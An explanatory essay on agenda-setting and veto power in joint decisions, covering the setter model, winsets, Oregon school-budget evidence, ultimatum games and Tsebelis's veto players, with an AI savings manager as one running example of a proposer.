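# Agenda-setting power and veto power: who controls a joint decision

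## Proposing and blocking as two kinds of control

Agenda-setting power is the power to decide which options come up for a decision. Veto power is the power to prevent a change by refusing to agree to it. Different parties often hold these powers. Suppose an AI system that manages someone's savings suggests moving 40 per cent of the money into shares. The money moves if the owner approves and otherwise stays where it is. The AI chooses what to suggest and the owner has the final say, so one could argue that either of them controls the decision.

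Economists and political scientists have studied this arrangement, usually called veto bargaining, since at least the 1970s, mostly in legislatures and budgeting. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, list many cases, including a legislature sending a bill to a president, a board putting a budget to the voters, and a subordinate bringing a superior an alternative to current policy. In each case one party, the proposer or agenda setter, decides which option or options go up for decision, and the other party, the vetoer, has to agree before anything changes. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, uses "veto player" for anyone in the vetoer's position, whether a single person such as a president or a body such as a legislative chamber or a party in a coalition government.

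Brain-computer interfaces, which read brain activity and turn it into commands, text or speech, raise the question of who controls a joint decision in a closer pairing of person and AI. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, has argued that even a benign AI would leave people behind. In remarks that Verdict reported, he presented "the option of merging with AI" as the way to keep up. OpenAI, in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), described interfaces that would rely on AI to "interpret intent" from noisy signals. That description leaves open what the person would decide and what they would only approve.

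### The two tests

When a university appoints a professor, a search committee may read the applications and send one name to the governing board, which either appoints that person or doesn't. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) mentions search committees as an example of this arrangement, along with prosecutors who choose the charges a jury will consider and estate agents who recommend a house to a client.

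Under the proposal test, a party controls a decision if it chooses what is on offer. The search committee passes this test. It may have read eighty applications, but the board sees only one, and the board's vote on that candidate cannot bring back any of the others. If the committee prefers a theorist to an experimentalist, it can propose a theorist, and if the board approves, it is approving a choice that the committee has largely made.

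On the veto test, a party controls a decision if no change can happen without its agreement. The board meets this test because no candidate can be appointed without the board's agreement, even if the committee is unanimous. The board's veto may also affect whom the committee chooses, even in a year when the board refuses nobody, because a sensible committee won't spend months on someone the board is bound to turn down.

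The tests are not fully symmetrical. The board fails the proposal test unless the rules let it nominate someone, but the committee passes the veto test too if that test is read literally. If only the committee may nominate candidates and it nominates none, the post stays empty even if the board wants it filled. Tsebelis's definitions allow for this overlap, since they define an agenda setter as a veto player who makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals to the other veto players. Using the veto test to place control with the board in particular therefore requires a further premise, such as that the committee badly wants the post filled and would never withhold nominations.

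Both tests have defenders. The political scientist Elmer Eric Schattschneider, as quoted on the site Quotewise, called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, thought that the agenda alone could be used to control what a group decides, within limits they had not yet mapped. More recently, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) stated the proposal test in their title, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*.

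The veto test is the older one. Tsebelis traces it to Montesquieu, who wrote that the two parts of a legislature check each other by "the mutual privilege of refusing" and who thought liberty rested on such arrangements. In modern bargaining theory, Winter (1996), in *Voting and Vetoing*, considered the power of committee members with a veto excessive and looked for ways to reduce it. Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, describes the belief that power comes from voting rights as the standard intuition among theorists and in ordinary talk. He argues that constitution designers who rely on it may go badly wrong if they ignore who gets to make proposals.

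Kalandrakis also points out that the right to propose need not be written down. In some cultures people seldom interrupt a senior member of a council, and in a rowdy student assembly the loud and eloquent get their motions heard. So a reader of the university's statutes might find a board with a veto and a committee with a duty to advise, and miss that one long-serving committee member chooses every name.

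Arguments about one setting may not carry over to another. Kalandrakis models a committee that splits a fixed benefit, where whatever one member gains the others lose. Appointing a professor is different, because the committee and the board may both prefer a good candidate to an empty post and disagree only about which good candidate to appoint. Kartik and colleagues draw the same distinction between "dividing a dollar" and bargaining in which the parties' interests partly agree. The case of the person with the savings is presumably of the second kind.

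In either setting, it is useful to ask, as Kalandrakis does, what each party can expect to get if everyone behaves sensibly under the rules, instead of deciding in advance that some right amounts to power. Seen that way, the two tests are rival guesses about which right affects the outcome more. Checking such a guess requires a way to write down what the parties want and what happens if they fail to agree.

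### Ideal points, the fallback and the winset

The simplest way to compare possible outcomes is to put them on a line. Ganghof and Schulze, in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, use tax rates. A party with a veto likes a rate of 50 per cent best, and this is called its ideal point. The example assumes that the party likes other rates less the further they are from 50. If the present rate is 40, the party accepts a bill for 55, because 55 is five points from its ideal point and 40 is ten points away. It would refuse a bill for 35.

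Cameron and McCarty write this as a formula. If *p* is a party's ideal point and *x* is the outcome, the party values the outcome at

−|*x* − *p*|,

that is, at minus the distance between them. For the party with its ideal at 50, a rate of 40 is worth −10, a rate of 55 is worth −5 and a rate of 35 is worth −15. Kartik and colleagues square the distance for their vetoer, which gives −100, −25 and −225. The order of preference is the same, so the party gives the same answers to the same bills. The difference matters only when a party has to weigh a gamble, as a proposer does who can't be sure whether a bold offer will pass. Both formulas also treat an outcome five points too high as exactly as bad as one five points too low. That is a convenience, and plenty of real taxpayers would object to it.

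One can also put the search on a line, with candidates who mainly do research at one end and candidates who mainly teach at the other. This leaves out a lot, including the candidate's quality. Cameron and McCarty think that using a single line does little harm in the simpler models, and that most of the conclusions would still hold in several dimensions, provided each side acts as one person with one set of preferences. A committee of six may not act that way, but the models assume that it has already resolved its internal disagreements.

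The fallback is what happens if the vetoer refuses. In the tax example it is 40 per cent. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), a study of referendums on local spending, Romer and Rosenthal call it both the "status quo" and the "fall-back position", and many later writers just say "status quo". That phrase can mislead, because the fallback may not be the way things stand today. In Romer and Rosenthal's two examples, when voters turn down a budget, spending either stays at last year's level or falls to zero. Under the zero rule, a no vote brings about a drastic change. Tsebelis concedes in a footnote that "default outcome" would be more exact, but keeps "status quo" because the two usually coincide.

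It also matters who sets the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law generally fixes it and that the proposer can't change it. That is reasonable for a school budget but less safe for the savings, where whoever configures the software may decide what happens to the money if the owner says no or doesn't answer.

We can work out what a party would accept from its ideal point and its fallback. A party that wants 50 and has 40 prefers every rate between 40 and 60 to the current rate, because 60 is as far above its ideal as 40 is below. In general, if *p* is the ideal point and *q* is the fallback, the acceptable outcomes run from *q* to 2*p* − *q* (here, 2 × 50 − 40 = 60). At exactly 60 the party is indifferent. Romer and Rosenthal, like most of the literature, count an indifferent voter as a yes, a choice they describe as arbitrary and unimportant.

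If the government that drafts the bill wants a rate of 70, it prefers everything between 40 and 100 to the present rate of 40. Its range overlaps with the party's between 40 and 60. This overlap is the winset, the set of outcomes that everyone who must consent prefers to the fallback. If the government wanted 30 instead, it would prefer rates between 20 and 40, the ranges would not overlap, and the winset would be empty. Any rise would hurt the government and any cut would hurt the party, so the rate would stay at 40 no matter who drafted the bill.

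Tsebelis bases the winset on a modest assumption: no rational player would choose to accept an outcome it likes no better than the status quo, leaving aside cases in which someone pays it to accept. This seems hard to dispute for parties who know what they want and understand what they are agreeing to. But the winset only identifies which outcomes could replace the status quo. The rate could still end up anywhere between 40 and 60, depending on the form the proposal takes.

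### Offers, menus and amendable proposals

A take-it-or-leave-it offer is one proposal that the vetoer can accept or refuse but not change. If the government offers 55, the party can have 55 or 40. A menu is a set of options, and the vetoer can pick one or refuse them all. If the government offers 45, 50 and 55, the party can have any of those or 40. With an amendable proposal, the party can replace 55 with its own figure.

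In the university's case, these would be a single name, a shortlist of three, and a recommendation that the board may replace with any other applicant. Kartik and colleagues note that search committees sometimes put forward several candidates, much as salespeople show a customer part of the stock. Menus can be harder to spot in legislation. If a legislature authorises spending of *up to* some amount and the executive controls how the money goes out, the executive can choose any level from zero to the limit, so the bill is in effect a menu with a very large number of items.

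With the savings, too, the AI might offer one portfolio to accept or reject, three portfolios to choose from, or a slider for the share of the money that goes into equities. A slider that stops at 30 per cent limits the options even if it feels like free choice, so whoever set that limit is the proposer.

A party that can amend a proposal is a proposer as well as a vetoer. The proposal test is most plausible when only one party can propose options, and it loses force as more parties gain that right. Romer and Rosenthal describe the agenda setter as having a *monopoly*. Voters who dislike the setter's budget can't hold out for a better one, because nobody else is allowed to offer it. If the board could ask a rival committee for names, or the owner could ask a second AI for a portfolio, the party that proposed first would have much less of an advantage.

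### Refusing a proposal and preventing one

People often confuse three acts that affect whether things change. Proposing puts an option up for decision. Refusing a proposal keeps the fallback in place. Keeping an issue from coming up at all, usually called gatekeeping, also leaves the fallback in place, but without anyone having refused anything.

Different people or groups can decide whether to take up a question, propose an answer, and block it. Suppose a dean decides whether a university will fill a vacant chair this year but has no say over the candidates. A committee names one, and the board approves or declines. If the chair stays vacant, an outsider can't tell from the vacancy alone whether the dean never opened the search, the committee found nobody it liked, or the board turned somebody down. Only in the last case must there be a rejected candidate who knows what happened.

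In *Gatekeeping*, Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel define the gatekeeper's right narrowly, as the first mover's right to enforce the status quo on its own, and compare it with giving the same party an ordinary veto. As a gatekeeper, the dean has to decide whether to allow the search before knowing whom it would turn up, whereas with a veto the dean could see the name first.

A party with a monopoly on proposals usually has gatekeeping power too, because it can decline to propose something. In the savings example, the owner can reject every portfolio the AI suggests. But if the best use of the money is to pay off the mortgage and the AI never suggests it, rejecting portfolios won't add that option. The owner would have to propose it, and a system with only yes and no buttons doesn't allow that.

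## A single take-it-or-leave-it offer

In the tax example, the final rate could fall anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent. If one party makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse it, usually only one outcome in that range is possible. In their study of local budgets, Romer and Rosenthal worked out which outcome that is, and political scientists now call their account the setter model.

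Legislatures sometimes face offers of this kind. Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, cite American fast-track legislation, under which the president proposes a treaty that Congress can accept or reject but not amend. Many parliaments let a government turn a bill into a question of confidence, which has the same effect. In 1995, members of Italy's lower house proposed more than 150 amendments to the prime minister's budget. The prime minister invoked the confidence procedure, and the house passed the budget without the amendments.

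### Working out the offer

Let *q* be the fallback, *v* the vetoer's ideal point and *s* the proposer's ideal point, with *q* < *v* < *s*. Both parties then want to move in the same direction from the fallback, but the proposer wants to go further. The model also assumes that the proposer knows *v*, that there is only one vote, and that the vetoer compares the offer only with the fallback. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, and several of these assumptions matter a good deal.

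The easiest way to solve the model is to begin with the vetoer's answer, which is yes to anything from *q* up to 2*v* − *q*. The proposer can foresee this, so it goes as high as the vetoer will allow and stops early only if it reaches *s* first. The outcome is therefore

the smaller of *s* and 2*v* − *q*.

In the tax example, the government wanted 70 and the party would accept up to 60, so the rate ends up at 60.

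This example puts the fallback at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1, as *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) does. Suppose the vetoer's ideal is 0.3. The vetoer will accept anything up to 0.6, which is as far above its ideal as the fallback is below it, so the proposer offers 0.6 and gets it. The vetoer is no better off than if it had refused, and the proposer gets the whole benefit of agreeing.

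The vetoer accepts 0.6 only because indifference counts as a yes in the model. This convention matters little if the vetoer cares only about the outcome, since the proposer could offer 0.599 instead and the result would hardly change. It matters more if the vetoer has some other reason to say no, because 0.6 gives the vetoer less reason to say yes than any other offer they would accept.

If the roles are swapped, the party with its ideal at 0.3 proposes and the party with its ideal at 1 has the veto. The vetoer prefers anything between 0 and 2 to the fallback of 0, so the proposer can offer its own ideal, 0.3, and the vetoer will accept. The preferences and the fallback are unchanged, but the outcome falls from 0.6 to 0.3 because a different party makes the offer.

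The following table keeps the fallback at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1, and varies the vetoer's ideal. The last column shows how much closer the outcome is to the vetoer's ideal than the fallback was.

| Vetoer's ideal | Highest offer it accepts | Outcome | Vetoer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
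| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Once the vetoer's ideal reaches 0.5, the veto no longer restrains the proposer, which gets everything it wants. If the vetoer's ideal is below the fallback, the winset is empty and nothing passes. The vetoer does well near the bottom of the table only because its ideal is close to the proposer's.

The veto still has value. Without it, a proposer facing a party whose ideal is 0.3 would choose 1, which is 0.7 from that ideal. The veto cuts the distance to 0.3. It protects its holder from ending up worse off than under the fallback, but it doesn't secure any share of the improvement.

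A proposer who knows the vetoer's ideal also has no reason to offer a choice. If the menu included 0.4 as well as 0.6, the vetoer would take 0.4. In *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014) therefore take agenda-setting theory to predict that school districts allowed to put two budgets to the voters will put only one. A proposer has reason to offer a menu only when unsure what the vetoer will accept.

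The vetoer gains exactly zero only if the proposer can fine-tune the offer. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which a policy worth *x* to the proposer is worth 2 − *x* to the vetoer, who therefore benefits from any policy with *x* below 2. Chance determines which policies are workable. If there are eight of them and the proposer always picks its favourite among those that benefit both sides, the proposer can expect a payoff of 1.47 and the vetoer 0.53. The vetoer keeps about a quarter of the total because the proposer's best available policy is usually worth somewhat less than 2 to the proposer. A university search committee with eight plausible candidates is probably closer to this case than to one in which the proposer can fine-tune the offer.

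### Why a bad fallback helps the proposer

Until the outcome reaches the proposer's ideal, it equals 2*v* − *q*, so lowering the fallback *q* raises the outcome by the same amount. If the vetoer's ideal *v* is 0.3, the outcome is 0.4 with a fallback of 0.2, 0.5 with a fallback of 0.1, 0.6 with a fallback of 0, and 1 with a fallback of −0.4.

Romer and Rosenthal's setter is typically a professional, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget voters will approve and may sincerely believe the community needs it. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million. If a no vote leaves spending at $9 million, the superintendent can get $11 million. If a no vote closes the schools and cuts spending to zero, the formula gives $20 million.

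The $20 million figure assumes that voters dislike a budget that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. Romer and Rosenthal prove without this assumption that, for fallbacks below the median voter's favourite budget, a lower fallback lets the superintendent ask for at least as much. They require only that each voter has a favourite budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it on either side. If two fallbacks are both lower than the proposed budget, any voter who prefers the proposal to the higher fallback must also prefer it to the lower one. Every budget that can pass against the higher fallback can therefore also pass against the lower one. If the fallback is at or above the median voter's favourite budget, no larger budget can win a majority and spending stays at the fallback.

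A fallback can be bad for reasons other than low spending. In another of their examples, a highway department proposes to tear down an old bridge and build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on its replacement. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the condition of the old bridge would affect whether to replace it, but not the size of the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a bridge so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one, because the cheaper one isn't on the ballot.

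In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example with three voters, the voter whose limit the department has to respect changes several times as the condition of the old bridge improves. The voter with the middle ideal point is decisive at only some stages. Treating an electorate as one vetoer with one ideal point is therefore a simplification, even when everyone votes and the department knows everyone's preferences.

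In the model, voters can have less control over taxes when officials need their approval for every dollar, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. If officials can raise nothing without approval, a no vote means no spending, and officials can use that threat to get a large budget through. In the school example, the voter who wants $10 million ends up with $20 million. If the school board can levy $8 million without a vote, the fallback rises to $8 million and the most the board can get is $12 million, which is much closer to what the voter wants. If the board can levy exactly $10 million, the voter gets the budget they like best, and the board gains nothing by holding a referendum.

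This works only up to a point. If the board can levy $13 million without consent, it will spend $13 million and the voter can't stop it. A party with a veto benefits from a better fallback, which a power to tax without consent can provide, but that power can also push spending above what the party wants. The paradox also depends on the setter's monopoly on proposals. If voters could put their own $10 million budget on the ballot, they could require consent for every dollar without exposing themselves to the threat.

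Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to a bill that Congress was considering in the 1970s, which would have required federal programmes to justify their budgets from zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to get rid of outdated programmes. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that it could instead strengthen agencies whose work Congress couldn't bear to stop, particularly if busy committees had no time to draw up alternatives. They thought a fallback above zero would do more to hold down spending on that work. The same applies to software that manages someone's savings. If refusing a portfolio leaves the money in an account that pays no interest, the owner will have reason to accept a worse portfolio than if refusing leaves it in a sensible fund.

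### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered an unusually good test because its law set the fallback by formula. Without a vote, a school district could levy an amount based on its 1916 spending and growing by 6 per cent a year. By 1971, a base of $1,000 would have grown to roughly $25,000. A district with little or no base in 1916 still had a very low fallback, whatever its schools cost by then. This accident of history should affect spending if a superintendent controlled the agenda, but not if competition between proposals gave the median voter their favourite budget.

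In *If at First You Don't Succeed* (1982), Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal studied 111 Oregon districts that held budget elections in 1971. They estimated how much each district proposed to spend per pupil, allowing for income, the tax cost to households and the number of pupils per family. They also estimated that a district needed a fallback budget of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts whose fallback was just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it. The threat of closure was real, since some districts closed their schools for several months after failed votes.

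The other results fit the simple model less well. Above the threshold, the model predicts that a higher fallback leads to lower proposals, but Ladha and colleagues found that a fallback 10 per cent higher went with proposals nearly 2 per cent higher. They note that the predicted direction becomes unclear when the proposer is unsure who will vote. That may well be right, but it means the data are much better evidence for the effect of threatened school closures than for the formula 2*v* − *q*.

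The proposers also lost much more often than the model predicts. A superintendent who knew exactly what voters would accept would never lose, and would win with barely half the vote. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed their budgets on the first attempt. The typical first vote was about 53.5 per cent in favour, but results varied widely. The average proposal was $957 per pupil, and on the study's estimates, asking for $50 per pupil too much in an average district would have cut the expected yes vote to 44.6 per cent. A superintendent could therefore lose by misjudging the voters only slightly.

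The estimates suggest that voters took almost no account of state aid, which averaged about $229 per pupil. Districts would have received this aid even if the vote failed, and the average amount alone exceeded the $211 threshold. If voters had fully counted it, nearly all the districts would have been above the threshold. Part of the superintendents' advantage therefore seems to have come from voters believing that refusal would be worse than it was. In practice, a vetoer responds to the fallback it expects, so a proposer can benefit from not correcting a mistaken expectation.

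Later studies found mixed but broadly similar results. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) concluded that large Oregon districts holding referendums between 1981 and 1986 used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted. Ladha and colleagues had found that a dollar of state aid added about a dollar to spending in the 1971 data, whereas Stevens and Mason found that large districts used aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley also found differences by size among 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year. Large districts acted more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small ones stayed closer to what the median voter wanted.

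Comparing districts can mislead, because places with a small school system in 1916 may differ from other places in ways that the statistics miss. A change in the law provides a better comparison. In 1987 Oregon voters approved a "safety net" that let a district whose budget failed keep levying what it had levied the year before. This raised the fallback in districts where it had been very low. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared elections before and after the change and found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets. Oregon's voters had strengthened their own bargaining position by allowing some taxes to continue without their consent, much as the 1978 model implied.

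Districts could still suffer under the new fallback. Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, reported that 48 districts had ended up in the safety net. One of them, in Josephine County, had no art, music or physical education teachers and had temporarily stopped all bus service for its 5,600 pupils. The article covered a further proposal to give permanent tax bases to the 100 of Oregon's 303 districts that still had to ask voters for money every year. Those districts could then have raised their tax rates by up to 6 per cent a year without a vote. Supporters said the plan would make school funding stable and fair. In the setter model, it would also have reduced what a superintendent could gain by pointing to the consequences of a no vote.

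Such warnings can be sincere. *Direct Democracy and Administrative Disruption* compares Ohio school districts where a tax referendum narrowly passed with those where one narrowly failed. Administrators in districts where the vote failed tried to protect core functions, but failure still reduced spending on instruction, led teachers to leave and slowed growth in pupils' achievement. A superintendent can tell voters the truth about what refusal will do and still gain bargaining power from it.

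### Committees and ultimatum games

Field studies can't show exactly what each voter wanted or what the proposer knew. Experimenters can control both by paying people according to the outcome. *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller 1983) used laboratory committees to test the economist William Niskanen's theory that a government bureau with a monopoly on proposals can impose on a passive legislature whichever alternative it likes best among those that beat the status quo. In the experiments, the monopoly put the proposer in a good position to bargain with the committee but did not let it impose its favourite outcome. In the example with the vetoer's ideal at 0.3, that would mean an outcome somewhat below 0.6 that still depended on who made the offer.

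Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, ran committees under simple majority rule and under closed rules, which restrict amendments. They found that the core predicted the committees' choices fairly well. The core is the set of outcomes that no group with the power to make a change would agree to leave. This result doesn't contradict Eavey and Miller. In the two-party example, the core includes everything from 0.3 to 0.6, because both sides prefer any of these outcomes to the fallback and no move away from one of them would please both sides. A committee that bargained its way to 0.45 would therefore fit the core but contradict the setter model, which predicts only 0.6.

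The best-known evidence about refusal comes from a simpler experiment, the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a stranger, the responder, a share of a sum of money, say $10. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first of many such experiments in 1982. Proposers typically offer around 40 per cent, and responders refuse roughly half of the offers below 20 per cent, giving up their own share to stop the proposer from getting a larger one.

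Proposers are probably generous partly because they fear rejection. When experimenters take away the responder's right to refuse, proposers usually give less, although many still give something. Responders therefore gain more from the veto than the simple theory predicts, even in rounds where nobody uses it.

These results may not carry over to budgets or appointments, because the players in an ultimatum game divide a fixed sum and both can see the split. Voters who think a school budget is too large may still believe that the superintendent wants it for the children's sake, and they may not know how much the superintendent stands to gain. People can resent an unequal bargain only if they know something about what the other side is getting, and Oregon's voters seem not to have known even what their district received from the state.

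### Fairness and reputation

Suppose, though, that the vetoer does know and does mind. One way to model this is to subtract a penalty from the vetoer's gain when the proposer gains more. Take the earlier example, with the fallback at 0, the vetoer's ideal at 0.3 and the proposer's at 1. For an offer *x* between 0.3 and 1, the proposer gains *x* compared with the fallback and the vetoer gains 0.6 − *x*. The proposer's advantage is the difference, 2*x* − 0.6. If the vetoer gives this advantage a weight of *w*, it accepts only when

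0.6 − *x* ≥ *w*(2*x* − 0.6).

When the weight *w* is 0, the limit is 0.6, as before. The limit falls to 0.45 when *w* is 0.5 and to 0.4 when *w* is 1. As *w* grows, the limit approaches 0.3, which is both the vetoer's ideal and the point where the two sides gain equally. A vetoer that hates unequal bargains can therefore end up with nearly what it would have chosen as proposer. This calculation treats the two parties' gains as comparable, which is easier to defend for dollars than for school policy.

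A worse fallback still helps the proposer when the vetoer cares about fairness, but it helps less. If the fallback fell to −0.4, a vetoer who cared only about the outcome would accept 1. A vetoer who gives inequality a weight of one half would accept up to 0.65, compared with 0.45 when the fallback was 0, so the proposer gains half as much from the worse fallback. People may refuse a bad deal on principle when refusing does them little harm, but find it harder to refuse when doing so would close their children's school.

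Both sides also lose if the proposer misjudges what the vetoer will accept. If the proposer offers 0.6 to a vetoer whose limit is 0.45, the vetoer refuses and both are left at 0, even though both would have preferred 0.4. A proposer who is unsure of the vetoer's limit may therefore do better to ask for less.

A vetoer who doesn't care about fairness can get the same benefit if proposers believe that it will refuse. If a board is known to reject everything above 0.4, the proposer has to choose between 0.4 and the fallback of 0, so it offers 0.4. A board known to reject everything except its own ideal would get 0.3, as if it had the right to propose. In the setter model, then, the proposer has an advantage partly because only it can commit itself. It makes one offer and can't come back with a better one, while the vetoer decides afterwards, when it no longer has a reason to hold out. Ali and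 colleagues similarly note that in their own model, a responder who could commit in advance would reject some proposals that benefit both sides, to push the proposer towards ones better for her.

It is hard to get proposers to believe this threat. If there is only one decision and the proposer offers 0.5, the board gains 0.1 by breaking its word and accepting, so an announcement alone shouldn't worry the proposer. A board that expects to face more decisions of the same kind may have reason to keep its word. It loses 0.1 today by refusing 0.5, but if later proposers respond by offering 0.4 instead of 0.6, it gains 0.2 each time. If the first proposer follows the setter model and offers 0.6, the board can start building its reputation without losing anything, since it is indifferent between that offer and the fallback, while the proposer loses the entire 0.6 when the board refuses.

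If everyone knows which decision will be the last, this reasoning starts to break down. In the last round the board has no later offers to influence, so it should accept anything up to 0.6. The proposer knows this, so a refusal in the round before gives it no reason to offer more, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. The ultimatum experiments suggest why reputations might still matter. Some people refuse unfair offers even when refusing leaves them worse off, and a proposer that can't tell whether it is facing one of them has reason to take an earlier refusal seriously.

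Individuals and small boards can build this kind of reputation more easily than large electorates. A president can explain a veto and say what would change the decision, as Barack Obama did in a veto message that Ali and colleagues quote. Thousands of voters can't easily agree to hold out for a smaller budget. In the 1971 Oregon elections, 42 districts lost their first vote and tried again. According to Ladha and colleagues, 16 of them proposed the same budget again and three asked for slightly more. Only ten cut their proposals by more than 2 per cent, so most of these electorates gained almost nothing in the next offer by showing that they were willing to refuse.

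Proposers can acquire reputations too. When Senator James Buckley proposed amendments in committee to delete 44 public works projects, the other members voted them all down and cut projects in Buckley's home state. Dahm and Glazer use such cases to argue that the 1978 model understates the power of a setter who will control the agenda again. In their own model, legislators approve a policy that leaves all of them worse off than the fallback, because each fears that voting no will exclude them from later benefits.

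## Several vetoers, and vetoes that change nothing

Many decisions need the consent of more than two parties. An American bill has to pass the House and the Senate and then get the president's signature, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A coalition government in Europe can usually change the law only if all its member parties agree. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared systems like these by their capacity to change policy. He argued that this capacity falls as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. A divided chamber makes change easier because a proposer who can't win one majority there may find another.

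Tsebelis calls the difficulty of making a significant change "policy stability". The term doesn't imply approval, since, as Tsebelis (2000) remarks in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, whether people like stability depends on whether they like the present policy.

Tsebelis's theory groups Italy with the United States because both have several veto players, although Italy has a parliamentary system with many parties and the United States has a presidential system with two. Greece and the United Kingdom, where a single party usually governed when he was writing, have one veto player each.

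### Two parties on a plane

Suppose two coalition parties, A and B, are negotiating over taxes (the horizontal axis) and defence spending (the vertical axis). A's ideal point is (0, 0) and B's is (4, 0), so they agree about defence but disagree about taxes. The fallback is (2, 3), with taxes halfway between their ideal levels and more defence spending than either wants.

Each party judges an outcome by its straight-line distance from the party's ideal point, so it cares equally about a unit of tax and a unit of defence. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out how much depends on this assumption. If the parties cared about different issues, even a large number of them could easily agree on a change.

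The fallback is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.61, units from each ideal point, so A accepts anything inside a circle of that radius around (0, 0), and B accepts anything inside a circle of the same size around (4, 0). The winset is the overlap of the two circles, about 13.6 square units.

If a third party, C, with its ideal at (2, 2), also has a veto, the winset shrinks to about 2.7, because C's ideal is only one unit from the fallback and C therefore accepts very little. Another vetoer can never enlarge the winset, because it only adds a condition that a proposal has to meet.

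The winset can shrink even when both parties are further from the fallback. With C left out again, A moved to (−4, 0) and B moved to (8, 0), the greater distance means each party accepts a wider range of outcomes than before. But the winset falls to about 5.7, because the parties now want to move in more nearly opposite directions.

Tsebelis uses the European Community, the forerunner of today's Union, as an example of the reverse process. Its Council of Ministers, where the national governments vote, normally decided by unanimity, so every government had a veto. After the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, the members introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. But the same treaty committed the governments to completing that market, so the increase in legislation probably came partly from what they wanted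 and not only from the easier voting rule.

### What the right to propose is worth

With the fallback at (2, 3), A's best take-it-or-leave-it offer is about (0.39, 0), the point in B's circle closest to A's ideal. If B makes the offer instead, the outcome is about (3.61, 0). Either way, the proposer gets nearly everything it wants on taxes.

With the fallback at (2, 0.5), the offers are (1.94, 0) and (2.06, 0). It hardly matters who proposes.

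| Required parties | Fallback | Area of winset | A's best offer | B's best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0), B (4, 0) | (2, 3) | 13.6 | (0.39, 0) | (3.61, 0) |
| A, B and C (2, 2) | (2, 3) | 2.7 | (1.29, 1.29) | (2.71, 1.29) |
| A (−4, 0), B (8, 0) | (2, 3) | 5.7 | (1.29, 0) | (2.71, 0) |
| A (0, 0), B (4, 0) | (2, 0.5) | 0.08 | (1.94, 0) | (2.06, 0) |
| A (0, 0), B (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | none | none |

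Tsebelis states the general claim that the smaller the set of outcomes that can replace the status quo, the less agenda setting matters, and that where no change is possible, it makes no difference who controls the agenda. For two parties, if neither can get its ideal point outright, the gap between their offers is the distance from A to B by way of the fallback, minus the direct distance. With the fallback at (2, 3), the gap is 3.61 + 3.61 − 4, or about 3.2. At (2, 0.5) it is about 0.12, and at (2, 0) it is zero because the fallback lies on the direct route.

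The proposer's *share* of the gain doesn't fall, however. In the fourth row of the table, the available gain is much smaller than in the first row, but A still leaves B with none of it.

When the parties can't agree on any change, someone who can alter the fallback without their consent can gain power. Suppose the policy is at (1, 0) and a court reinterprets the law so that it moves to (3, 0). A wants to reverse the ruling, but B prefers the new position and refuses. The court could have chosen any point between A and B without being reversed. Tsebelis uses this argument to explain why the European Court of Justice did so much to advance integration while the governments needed unanimity, which let their vetoes protect the court's changes to the law. He also uses it to explain why the court's role declined once the governments could legislate by qualified majority.

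### Absorbed vetoes

Some vetoes block nothing. Suppose a couple and the AI that manages their savings must all agree to any change in how much they hold in shares. The AI favours 70 per cent, one partner favours 50 and the other favours 30. Any change that suits both the AI and the partner who favours 30 also suits the partner who favours 50, so the middle partner's veto never stops a change the other two would accept. In Tsebelis's terms, the other two absorb that veto.

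The same holds on a plane. If C is at (2, 0), halfway between A and B, and both A and B prefer some new policy X to the fallback, then A and B are both on X's side of the line that separates the points closer to X from the points closer to the fallback. Everything between them is on that side too, so C also prefers X. With more required parties, a veto changes nothing if its holder's ideal point is inside the shape whose corners are the others' ideal points. Tsebelis, who credits this proof to Macartan Humphreys, had earlier counted a veto as absorbed only if its holder had the same position as another veto player.

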